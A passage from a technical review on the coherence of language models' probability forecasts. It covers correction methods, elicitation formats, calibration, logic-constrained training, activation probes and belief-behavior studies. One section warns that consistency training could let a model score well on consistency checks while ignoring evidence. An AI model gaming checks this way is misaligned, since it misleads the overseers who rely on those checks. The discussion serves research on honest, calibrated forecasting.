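The system became more consistent on the checks it used for correction, and more so with extra rounds of correction. Consistency improved most for negations and least for the rule about conditional forecasts. Correcting for negations and paraphrases together improved consistency on both. However, the system's forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

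Negation may be the easiest case because negating a question twice gives back the original. The correction therefore uses nearly the same pair of answers for a question and its negation, whereas a question has many possible paraphrases and consequences.

The theorem covers the total error on a whole set of related questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps the corrected forecast for only one of them, so the lack of a reliable gain in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem. If Florida has no hurricane, raising the forecast from 0.40 to 0.43 makes it worse, even though the pair as a whole improves. Combining two answers can still help on average. When Yang and colleagues averaged each forecast with the one implied by the probability of "no", calibration usually improved.

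If the main problem were independent noise in single answers, combining related answers should have reduced it and improved results on the other checks too. Those results did not reliably improve, which suggests a more persistent problem. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a few versions of the system built on one older model.

### Asking for several estimates

Jhang's method of asking for five weighted estimates in one reply moved answers away from the ends of the scale. Jhang's follow-up, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), tested whether the method also reduces known errors of judgment. The first stage tested six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in five experiments, one on conjunctions.

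One conjunction item describes a man called Tomasz who spends nearly every weekend hiking and keeps a list of the birds he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it is that he works as a long-distance truck driver and belongs to a local birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

Jhang preregistered 45 tests. Eleven confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect was larger than the smallest size Jhang had decided would matter, and it was harmful. In that test, GPT-OSS-120B was told that an outcome had already happened and was asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. The five-estimate format moved its answers further from 100%. None of the tests showed a benefit of meaningful size on the conjunction items.

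A later stage measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights made the models' estimates worse, increasing the average error on problems about updating probabilities by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a simple average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

The five estimates also come from a single reply, so they can share a mistake. A model that overrates a conjunction because it fits the story can do so in all five, and averaging won't remove the error.

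### Calibration fixes

Calibration methods try to make stated probabilities match how often claims come true. A common one multiplies the log-odds of every answer by the same positive number, chosen using past questions. This never changes which of two answers is higher, so it cannot remove a violation, and it can make the violation larger. For example, a multiplier of 1.5, which would suit an underconfident model, turns 0.40 and 0.46 into about 0.35 and 0.44, widening the reversal from six points to about nine.

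Adding or subtracting a fixed amount also does little to correct errors that differ from question to question. Potash found that most of the persistent gaps between models' direct and rebuilt answers were of this kind. Claude Haiku 5.5's persistent gap was 0.35 in log-odds. Its direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its rebuilt ones, but removing that average difference would reduce the gap only to 0.32. Correcting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers in the same way would reduce its gap from 0.28 to 0.26.

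*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* claims more broadly that common changes that improve calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but its results are more mixed. The table shows how three changes affect confidence, which is measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree. Lower numbers are better. Under the product rule, confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first.

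| Change | Calibration error | Deviation from the product rule | Difference between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" (Llama 3 8B) | 0.271 to 0.212 | 0.244 to 0.144 | 0.498 to 0.488 |
| Further training on human preferences (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.365 to 0.325 | 15% worse | not reported |
| Sampling 16 answers instead of 4 (six models) | 0.436 to 0.339 | not reported | 0.438 to 0.508 |

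Step-by-step reasoning reduced the deviation from the product rule by 41% but hardly changed the model's sensitivity to paraphrasing. Training on human preferences improved calibration, but the model's confidence then distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The paper doesn't report how any of these changes affected the share of cases where a model was more confident in the harder question, which is the measure closest to the monotonicity rule. The comparisons also used only 200 questions per task, and the standard error for Llama 3 8B on the harder-question test implies that only about 35 of those were usable.

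### Training with logical constraints

Training could in principle deal with the cause of the incoherence. One method adds a penalty for breaking a logical constraint to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes a version called the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the constraint holds, calculated as if the claims were independent. When a specific claim entails a general one, the only forbidden case is that the specific claim is true and the general one false, so the loss is

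−log(1 − P(specific) × (1 − P(general))).

This loss is the negative logarithm of the score that Richardson and colleagues used for fleas and insects, and it shares that score's weakness as a test of coherence. The Florida answers of 0.40 and 0.46 give a loss of 0.32, but coherent answers of 0.40 for any hurricane and 0.30 for a major one also give a loss, of 0.20. The loss reaches zero only if the specific claim gets a probability of 0 or the general one gets 1, so it pushes a model towards certainty. By contrast, a penalty on the shortfall is zero for every coherent pair.

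Researchers have mostly used such methods on puzzles with definite answers, where certainty is a reasonable goal. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) introduces an approximation for models that write one token at a time, since the exact calculation is intractable for such models. The approximation greatly improved the base model's ability to produce consistent solutions to Sudoku and shortest-path problems, which is a different skill from reporting coherent probabilities for uncertain events.

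### Training on probabilities

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarizes several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. Betz and Richardson (2023) found that self-training improved the coherence of language models that had learned from synthetic data. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the predictions of a system that updates its probabilities correctly, and the resulting improvement carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2026) used a self-consistency loss to reduce violations of the rule that forecasters shouldn't expect their own forecasts to drift in a particular direction.

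The most relevant result comes from Chandak and colleagues, who in 2025 trained a forecasting model by rewarding it according to what happened. According to Andrews, violations on the benchmark of Paleka and colleagues fell, although the training didn't target consistency. This fits the dominance theorem, which implies that an incoherent forecaster can always do better by becoming coherent if the reward is a proper scoring rule. By contrast, ArbitrageForecaster's corrections for consistency didn't reliably improve accuracy. This may be because models become more consistent as they learn more about the events, and correcting their numbers adds no such knowledge.

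However, outcomes give only a weak signal about any one reversal. Correcting the Florida pair guarantees an improvement of only 0.0009 in the Brier score. A forecast of 0.43 scores 0.185 if the event doesn't happen and 0.325 if it does, so luck affects the score far more than the correction does. A direct penalty for incoherence avoids this noise and can also use questions that won't resolve for years.

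Andrews proposes such a penalty but reports no experiments with it. A developer would build sets of events from a few basic cases, as in the stock-return test, and set the penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee. The penalty is zero only when the whole set of answers is coherent, so satisfying a single rule, such as the negation rule, would not be enough. Andrews would keep the model in one role for each set of questions and describe the same events in several ways, so that differences between paraphrases also count as violations.

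Andrews and Sarkar likewise suggest rewarding a model for its answers to a group of questions instead of one at a time. They hope this would teach it to consider related events even when a user asks about only one. Andrews also mentions a consistency reward for forecasters that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025. Both proposals are untested as well.

The AI safety organization LawZero wants to train a new kind of system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Predictor" that estimates the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution and the available data. It could answer a question directly, or estimate how likely each possible explanation is and average over the explanations. Potash notes that the training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities among these explanations, so the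 two methods should agree in a well-trained Predictor.

The training data would also separate what people say from what is true. Most text would enter as a record that a source made a claim, and the claim would be a separate statement whose truth the Predictor has to infer. This addresses the worry that a model rates sentences by how natural they sound, because the probability that someone writes "a major hurricane will hit Florida" would be separate from the probability that the hurricane hits.

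LawZero's theoretical paper sets out requirements for converting the data in this way but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real Predictor would never represent a perfectly consistent distribution.

### How consistency training could reward uninformative answers

A penalty for incoherence contains no information about the world. If training penalized only the shortfall between the two Florida answers, it would raise 0.40 and lower 0.46 until they were equal, even if most Florida hurricanes were not major ones. A model that answered 50% to everything would receive no penalty, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on consistency checks without forecasting any better.

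Andrews proposes using a complete set of events, which rules out a constant 50% but not every uninformative answer. On the stock-return questions, a model could ignore the 60 past returns, give each of the four bins 25% every time, and add up the bins to get probabilities for the other ten events. No bettor could guarantee a profit against that model. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, the model's Brier score would be about 0.214, within the range of 0.197 to 0.216 for the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. Rewarding coherence alone could therefore produce a model that ignores the evidence, and its accuracy on this task would hardly reveal the problem.

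Andrews accepts that coherence doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate, and intends the penalty to supplement other training signals. Rewarding accuracy as well would reduce the reward for always giving the same probability, at least on subjects that are easier to predict than the next day's stock returns. LawZero's design is similar because its objective is supposed to be minimized only by the posterior, which depends on the data.

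Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing at random from many kinds of consistency check and having an adversary look for questions on which the model is likely to contradict itself. These measures would make it harder for a model to learn a trick that works on only one kind of check. They would not detect the model that gives every bin 25%, because it never contradicts itself. To detect it, a developer would have to vary the evidence in the prompt and see whether its forecasts change.

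## Internal representations and choices

A model could have sensible internal probability estimates and still report them badly. Suppose it internally estimates a 50% chance of a hurricane hitting Florida and a 30% chance of a major one, but writes 40% and 46%. Only the written answers break the monotonicity rule. Researchers have looked for internal estimates in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, and in the choices it makes when asked to act.

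### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether language models have degrees of confidence at all. They defend three claims, about what researchers mean when they attribute confidence to a model, whether that confidence exists, and whether anyone can measure it.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who call a model "75% confident" usually mean it literally. The phrase can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers apply it to claims about the world. They also mean more than that the model produces useful numbers. Many of them want honest models, and they point out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

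Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They mean real internal states that help to cause behavior, as credences do in people. One argument is that such states would explain abilities like navigating a simulated space by text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. Researchers can also predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but the model might only sort statements into true and false, without representing degrees of confidence.

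The epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual readouts may not measure them. A written number is one random draw from several that the model could have written. Repeated sampling avoids relying on a single draw, but the results depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. If a model says "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it says "yes" 69% of the time at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using 1, the usual value in training, but they know of no mechanism that would make answer frequencies match credences even at that temperature. Token probabilities can also be hard to convert into a credence. If a model gives 0.70 to "yes" and 0.12 to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two.

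These objections matter less for the order of two claims than for their exact probabilities. With only two possible answers, changing the temperature multiplies every claim's log-odds by the same positive number, so it can't change which claim gets the higher probability. The objection about random draws is also weaker for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeats its answer, though a model's answers can still misstate its estimate in the same way every time.

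### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs many statements through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each statement true or false. The simplest probe then learns a weight for each activation and calculates

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability. The model itself stays unchanged.

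A probe can predict truth well and still break the monotonicity rule. Suppose Linda owns a spaniel, and a probe gives 0.98 to "Linda owns a spaniel" and 0.95 to "Linda owns a dog". Both scores are above 0.5, so the probe classifies both statements correctly, but it scores the more specific one higher. Training moves each score towards its statement's label without comparing the two scores. A perfect probe would give every true statement 1 and every false one 0, which can't produce a violation. The problem therefore arises with claims that get intermediate scores, which include most forecasts.

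The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubt that existing probes find beliefs. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did well on new statements of the same kind, but five of six did worse than chance on negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes still did poorly when the training data included other negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some property that correlated with truth in the original data, such as being true and commonly believed.

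Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for scores that sum to about 1 for a statement and its negation, while pushing them towards 0 and 1. Its accuracy on the same model was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. They argue that coherence isn't enough to identify truth, because scores for other properties can be coherent too. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also sum to 1.

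Nested claims could reveal faults in some probes that pass this negation test. "Whales are mammals" entails "Whales are vertebrates", so it can't be more probable, but people say it far more often. A probe that had learned to detect familiar statements would probably score it higher. That error would come from the probe, and the model's own estimates might still be coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the probe's probabilities may not be the model's credences, because training rewards the probe for them but never the language model.

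Later probes did better on compound statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or". But the paper tested only whether the probes could distinguish true statements from false ones, and a probe could do that while still scoring "A and B" higher than A.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that a statement's probe score often changed with preceding sentences that should have made no difference. They also altered a premise's activations along the direction their probes had found, and the results suggest that these directions play a part in how a model draws inferences from context. Probes may therefore detect something the model uses, though it might not be belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe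 What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. That would be a serious problem for testing the monotonicity rule, because such a probe would favor the detailed claims that sound most natural.

### Whether activations contain better estimates

If models misreport their credences, a readout from their activations should do better than the numbers they write, and in some tests it does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast events. Their probes, which estimated whether its forecasts were correct, were much better calibrated than its written confidence. The same was true for two GLM models. In the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B, the answer and confidence were largely fixed before the model began to reason, so its written reasoning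 may not have produced them.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes beat written confidence in three domains, nearly halving the calibration error on factual recall and logical reasoning.

Better calibration alone is weak evidence that the model already had a better estimate internally. The probe learns from labeled outcomes, so it can correct a systematic error even if the model's activations contain no information about that error. For example, if a model writes 90% for answers that are right 70% of the time, a probe can learn to give 70%. Such corrections don't affect AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so AUROC is a better measure here. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, the probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher than that of the written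 numbers on recall and reasoning, which suggests that the activations contained information the written numbers lacked.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, reached the opposite conclusion on most of their tests. They compared the average activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, and used the difference to judge new answers. Across 12 models and three tests of knowledge, this method always did worse than the model's own choice among lettered options, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it did better than the model's choice in 11 of the 12 models.

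These findings can be reconciled, because the studies that favored probes compared them with written confidence, while Armstrong and colleagues compared their probes with the answer the output layer favored. A model could have good information in both its activations and its output layer, and lose some of it when it writes a number. But none of these studies compared estimates for related claims, so even the better estimates could be incoherent.

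### Coherence conditions on activations

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested whether probe probabilities for related statements were consistent with each other. Their September study used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The newest model dates from March 2025. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

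Dies and colleagues' main probe sorted statements into three categories: true, false and neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers trained the probe on about 55% of the statements, calibrated it on another 20% and tested it on the rest. Calibration meant fitting a formula that turned the probe's raw scores into three probabilities matching the known labels. The researchers accept that this match doesn't prove that the probabilities are the model's credences.

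To measure how one statement bears on another, they built sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained a separate probe on them. In the logic they adopted, such a sentence has the same value as P, unless x is false, in which case its value is "neither". Writing T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither, the three sets of probabilities are coherent only if

T(given x, P) ≤ T(P)

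F(given x, P) ≤ F(P)

F(x) ≤ N(given x, P) ≤ N(P) + F(x).

The first condition is a form of the monotonicity rule, because "Given x, P" can be true only where P is true. It is therefore the closest test so far of how activations represent specific and general claims.

At most 0.21% of the pairs in any combination of model and subject met all the conditions exactly, but the last condition is very hard to satisfy. Suppose P gets 0.90 for true, 0.06 for false and 0.04 for neither, and x gets 0.15 for false. The "neither" probability for "Given x, P" must then fall between 0.15 and 0.19. This range is only as wide as N(P), which is tiny whenever the probe assigns a high probability to P being true or to P being false. Two separately trained probes will seldom agree that closely. By contrast, two random numbers satisfy the ordinary monotonicity rule half the time.

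Dies and colleagues therefore also measured how much the nine probabilities for each pair had to change to become coherent. They used the root mean square of the changes, an average that gives extra weight to large ones. The typical value limits how badly the first condition can have failed, because correcting a reversal of a given size requires changing several of the nine probabilities.

| Subject | Typical adjustment | Largest possible reversal at that adjustment |
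|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Uses of medicines | 0.052 | 0.18 |
| Word definitions | 0.062 | 0.21 |

The last column follows from the requirement that each set of three probabilities sum to 1. For cities, the typical pair was either in order or only slightly reversed. The averages for medicines and definitions are consistent with large reversals but don't show that any occurred.

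Violating the first condition is also not necessarily a mistake. In ordinary English, "Given that a hurricane hits Florida, a major one does" is more probable than "A major hurricane hits Florida". A model that represented the usual meaning would violate the condition, but the effect was probably small because most pairs in this study were about unrelated facts. Using another probe, Dies and colleagues got different probabilities for "x and P" and "P and x", which is harder to justify because the two mean the same thing. Either the activations or the probe must depend on the wording as well as the claim.

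### One belief behind many choices

An observer can also infer credences from behavior, as economists do, for example, from the prices at which people will bet. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single hidden number could explain many different responses to the same case.

The nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to decide whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each model answered 16 questions per case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 for a yes/no decision.

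Many of the questions presented the same choice in different ways. For example, a bet might win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/3. Other questions included an instruction to act if the probability exceeded 33.3%, or described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm. A consistent decision-maker who cares only about the average result would answer all three the same way.

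Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had one hidden belief z, and that the log-odds of a "yes" decision were

α + β × log-odds(z), with β above zero.

The values of α and β could differ between questions. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's responses and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

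The written probability was also a good measure of the hidden belief. In the best models, it alone gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they tested for it. So misreported beliefs seem to be a poor general explanation for strong models' incoherent probabilities, at least in these domains.

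However, the study doesn't test whether beliefs about different events are consistent with each other, because each z belongs to one case and one event. Suppose a model's hidden belief is 0.40 for any Florida hurricane and 0.46 for a major one, and it follows those numbers in every decision. The model would pass because an observer could predict all its choices, even though a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guaranteed it a loss. A model that rated each sentence by plausibility would also pass, as long as the same rating guided all its responses to that sentence.

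The beliefs also shifted while a model reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then continue each one several times. About half the variation in the written probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Two sessions about a hurricane could therefore give incompatible answers even if the model accurately reported its conclusion in each.

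### Whether actions reveal more than the number

The February 2026 paper *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which Wilder also co-wrote, examines whether models act on information that their stated probabilities leave out. It tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each. Models gave a probability in one session and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

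If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's condition, the model's action shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis any better. In a statistical test, the action added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. The table shows how much including the action reduced the squared error of the predictions.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
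|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

A model's actions can provide information that its stated probabilities don't, even when both reflect the same belief. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.44, but it writes 40%. If it makes a diagnosis only when its estimate is above 0.42, the diagnosis shows an observer that the estimate is higher than the rounded number. Random variation has a similar effect. A number and an action from separate sessions are two imperfect measurements of the same estimate, so using both is usually more accurate than using one.

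The paper also checked whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with this pattern but inconclusive, and Llama failed on the fever task. This test concerns how a single probability guides action, so a model can pass it and still break the monotonicity rule.

A separate check did compare related probabilities, testing whether a patient's overall probability of disease matched the weighted average of the probabilities with and without a further fact, such as a symptom. The language models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model fitted to the true frequencies, and none was best throughout. Those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so acting on a stated probability and giving consistent probabilities seem to be separate abilities.

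### An experiment on nested claims

No published study appears to compare general and specific claims directly in a model's activations or in bets that the model chooses to make. The Dutch books in Andrews and Sarkar's work and in *From Prompts to Posteriors* use bets that the researchers calculated from stated probabilities, not bets that the models placed.

Such an experiment would start with several hundred hand-checked nested pairs of claims about future events. In many pairs, the added detail would make the claim sound more plausible, and in some, the longer claim would be the more general one. The model must have open weights so that researchers can read its activations.

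For the bets, the model would see one ticket per session and decide whether to buy it at a given price. Suppose it buys a ticket that pays $100 if a major hurricane hits Florida for $44, but refuses one that pays $100 if any hurricane hits Florida for $42. The refused ticket is cheaper and pays in every case where the other one does, so no attitude to risk can justify the choice. By varying the price and repeating each offer, researchers could find the price at which the model buys half the time. They should run the test with and without written reasoning, since a model that writes down a probability before deciding may just be repeating that number.

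To study the activations, the researchers would train a probe on unrelated statements and calibrate it on forecasts that have already resolved. They would apply it to one claim at a time, because a probe that assigned probabilities to every combination of two claims would make them coherent automatically. Its probability for "both true" would be part of its probability for either claim. The researchers would train 20 probes on different samples of statements to see which reversals persist. They would then compare those reversals with people's ratings of how plausible each claim sounds, to see whether the probes were measuring plausibility.

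The model would also write a probability for each claim in a separate session. The table shows what the main patterns would suggest if they held across wordings and repeated runs.

| Written numbers | Bets | Activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | In order | In order | The model reports its estimates badly |
| Reversed | Reversed | In order | Coherent information is present, but the model's answers don't use it |
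| Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | The estimates themselves are incoherent |
| In order | In order | Reversed | The probe measures something other than credence |

The third pattern would still be open to doubt if the probe's reversals matched the plausibility ratings, because the probe and the model's answers could be wrong for different reasons. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe found. If the model's bets and written numbers changed as well, the probe would be measuring something that guides the model's answers.

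## What the failures show about a model's picture of the world

In the hurricane chain, the answers rose from 40% for any Florida hurricane to 46% for a major one. At least four things could cause such a rise. The model might rate each sentence by how plausible or familiar it sounds. It might have coherent credences but report them with random error. It might answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Or it might have no settled credence about Florida hurricanes and form a new estimate from whatever information each prompt elicits.

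These explanations predict reversals in different places, so telling them apart takes more than one reversal. If the model rates plausibility, reversals should occur where the added detail improves the story, even if it makes the event much rarer. If the errors are random, reversals should mostly involve claims with similar probabilities. If the model misreads questions, its answers should depend on the wording and make sense as answers to a different question. If it works out a new estimate each time, conflicts should appear mainly between sessions, especially on questions where it has to supply its own evidence.

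### Noise in sound estimates

Costello and Watts worked out in detail what random error would do. In their model, a person estimates the probability of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability d. If the true share of rainy days is P, the person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of them and wrongly counts a fraction d of the dry days. The average estimate is therefore

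P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, a credence of 0.85 becomes 0.78 on average, and one of 0.12 becomes about 0.20. The errors are random, but they pull estimates towards 50%.

This pull does not change which of two claims gets the higher estimate on average, as long as d is below 0.5 and the same for both. The more specific claim therefore gets the higher estimate at most half the time, and something else would have to explain a model that rated it higher in 80% of sessions.

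Averaging repeated answers can make conjunction errors more common. When Costello and Watts simulated noisy judgments rounded to the nearest 10%, averaging two of them raised the error rate from 16% to 19%, because averaging broke ties and some of the ties became errors.

The noise model also predicts which rules of probability should hold on average. For any two claims,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

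Noise adds d to two of these terms and subtracts it through the other two, so noisy answers should still average zero. Other identities don't cancel it. For Florida in 2027, coherent answers satisfy

P(a major hurricane) + P(hurricanes, none of them major) − P(any hurricane) = 0,

but noisy answers should average d, because two terms add it and only one subtracts it. Identities with two more positive terms than negative ones should average 2d.

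People's answers fit these predictions well. In one experiment, 83 people estimated how likely different kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. They rated 49% of conjunctions as more likely than one of their parts, yet the first identity averaged only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, with 66 students, the four identities that should equal d averaged 23 to 27 points, and the two that should equal 2d averaged 49 and 53.

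However, many other habits would produce the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that always giving the same answer is one of them. Someone who answered 50% every time would miss by 0, 50 and 100 points on the three kinds of identity. These tests detect a pull towards the middle but not its cause.

The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, has a different cause for the pull. A person imagines N cases, counts those in which the claim is true, and combines the count with a prior expectation that works like β extra cases for the claim and β against it. If the underlying credence is θ, the average answer is

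(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

This is the formula from the noise model with d = β/(N + 2β), so the two models predict the same averages for every identity. The 2014 noise model predicts the same spread of repeated estimates for all claims, while the sampler predicts the largest spread near 50%. But a noise model in which people draw a limited sample of memories would predict that too.

Both models can produce lasting reversals if they process complicated claims less accurately than simple ones. Imannezhad and colleagues describe a version of the sampler that uses fewer cases for conjunctions, which pulls the average answer more strongly toward 50%. Suppose someone's underlying credences are 0.10 for a general claim and 0.08 for a specific one, with β = 1. With ten cases for the general claim, the average answer is 2/12, or 0.17. With five for the specific claim, it is 1.4/7, or 0.20, so the answers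 reverse even though the underlying credences are coherent. This can happen only when the specific claim's credence is below 50%, because above 50% the stronger pull would lower its answer. A persistent reversal therefore rules out simple noise, but it doesn't rule out coherent credences that are distorted when reported.

### The identities in language models

Zhu and Griffiths tested these identities on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England in 2025, or Britain and Greece having left the European Union by then, and asked for each probability separately. The balanced identities summed to nearly zero, and the others deviated further from zero as the surplus of positive terms grew, as in people. The larger models deviated less. Repeated answers varied most near 50%.

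Zhu and Griffiths suggest that predicting the next word is a kind of Bayesian inference, so a model might combine evidence with a prior as the sampler does. They accept that their results don't favor the sampler over the noise model. Their argument also assumes that a model's stated probability matches its underlying one, which is part of what is in dispute here.

Newer models don't all show this pattern. If the noise model described GPT-5, its probabilities for the four possible results in two states should have added up to 1 + 2d on average. The average sum differed from 1 by only 0.001, which implies a d of about 0.0005 at most. Noise that small could hardly explain why GPT-5 rated 18.8% of conjunctions as more probable than one of their parts. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's errors don't come from noise. But GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which probably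 included some of the other results for the same two states. It could have used those answers to make the four probabilities add up to 1, so their sum may be a poor measure of the noise in answers given further apart.

In the test by Li and colleagues, exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is either Y or Z". Jev's averages were 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for pairs. A d of 0.14 would produce almost exactly these errors, but it would also make Jev's answers to "the label is not X" about 0.047 too low, and they were 0.007 too high. Jev's repeated answers differed by only 0.012 on average, so the pull towards the middle didn't come from variation between runs.

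A pull towards 50% fits Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities even worse. It should have raised them for the statements whose correct probabilities average 1/3, but they were too low for all three kinds of statement. A general lean towards "no" would explain them better.

### Familiar sentences

According to the first explanation, a model rates a sentence by how familiar or plausible it sounds. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found something similar in judgments of entailment. In one of their pairs, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced such premises with random ones, in this case "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed.

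McKenna and colleagues also asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and took the answer as a sign of whether the model's training text supported it. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly accept an entailment if they had called the conclusion true. The researchers call this attestation bias.

The intended question should have been fairly clear, because the answer options included "entailment" and "neutral" and the prompts had worked examples with explanations. The models may still have answered a different question. The wording in the original dataset is "Given [premise], is it true that [conclusion]?", and someone who knows that Bush is a Texas politician might reasonably say yes.

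McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on word frequency. The same three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an entailment if the conclusion used a more common expression than the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman tested newer models for this bias in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025). They split a dataset by whether word frequency favored the right answer, and scored the models on a scale where guessing gets 50. Llama 3 70B scored 84 when frequency favored the right answer and 71 when it favored the wrong one.

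Further training on entailment strengthened this reliance. For Mistral 7B, it raised the score from 65 to 84 on the pairs where frequency helped, but only from 57 to 59 on the others. Most of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore came from pairs that the model could solve by using frequency as a shortcut.

A model that rated claims by how common their words are would put many nested chains in the right order, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of verbs in which the first entails the second, such as "whisper" and "talk", and found that the general verbs were nearly three times as frequent on average. The model would fail where the more specific word is more common. Every hurricane is a tropical cyclone, but Americans talk far more about hurricanes, so adding "A tropical cyclone makes landfall in Florida in 2027" to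 the hurricane chain would be a good test.

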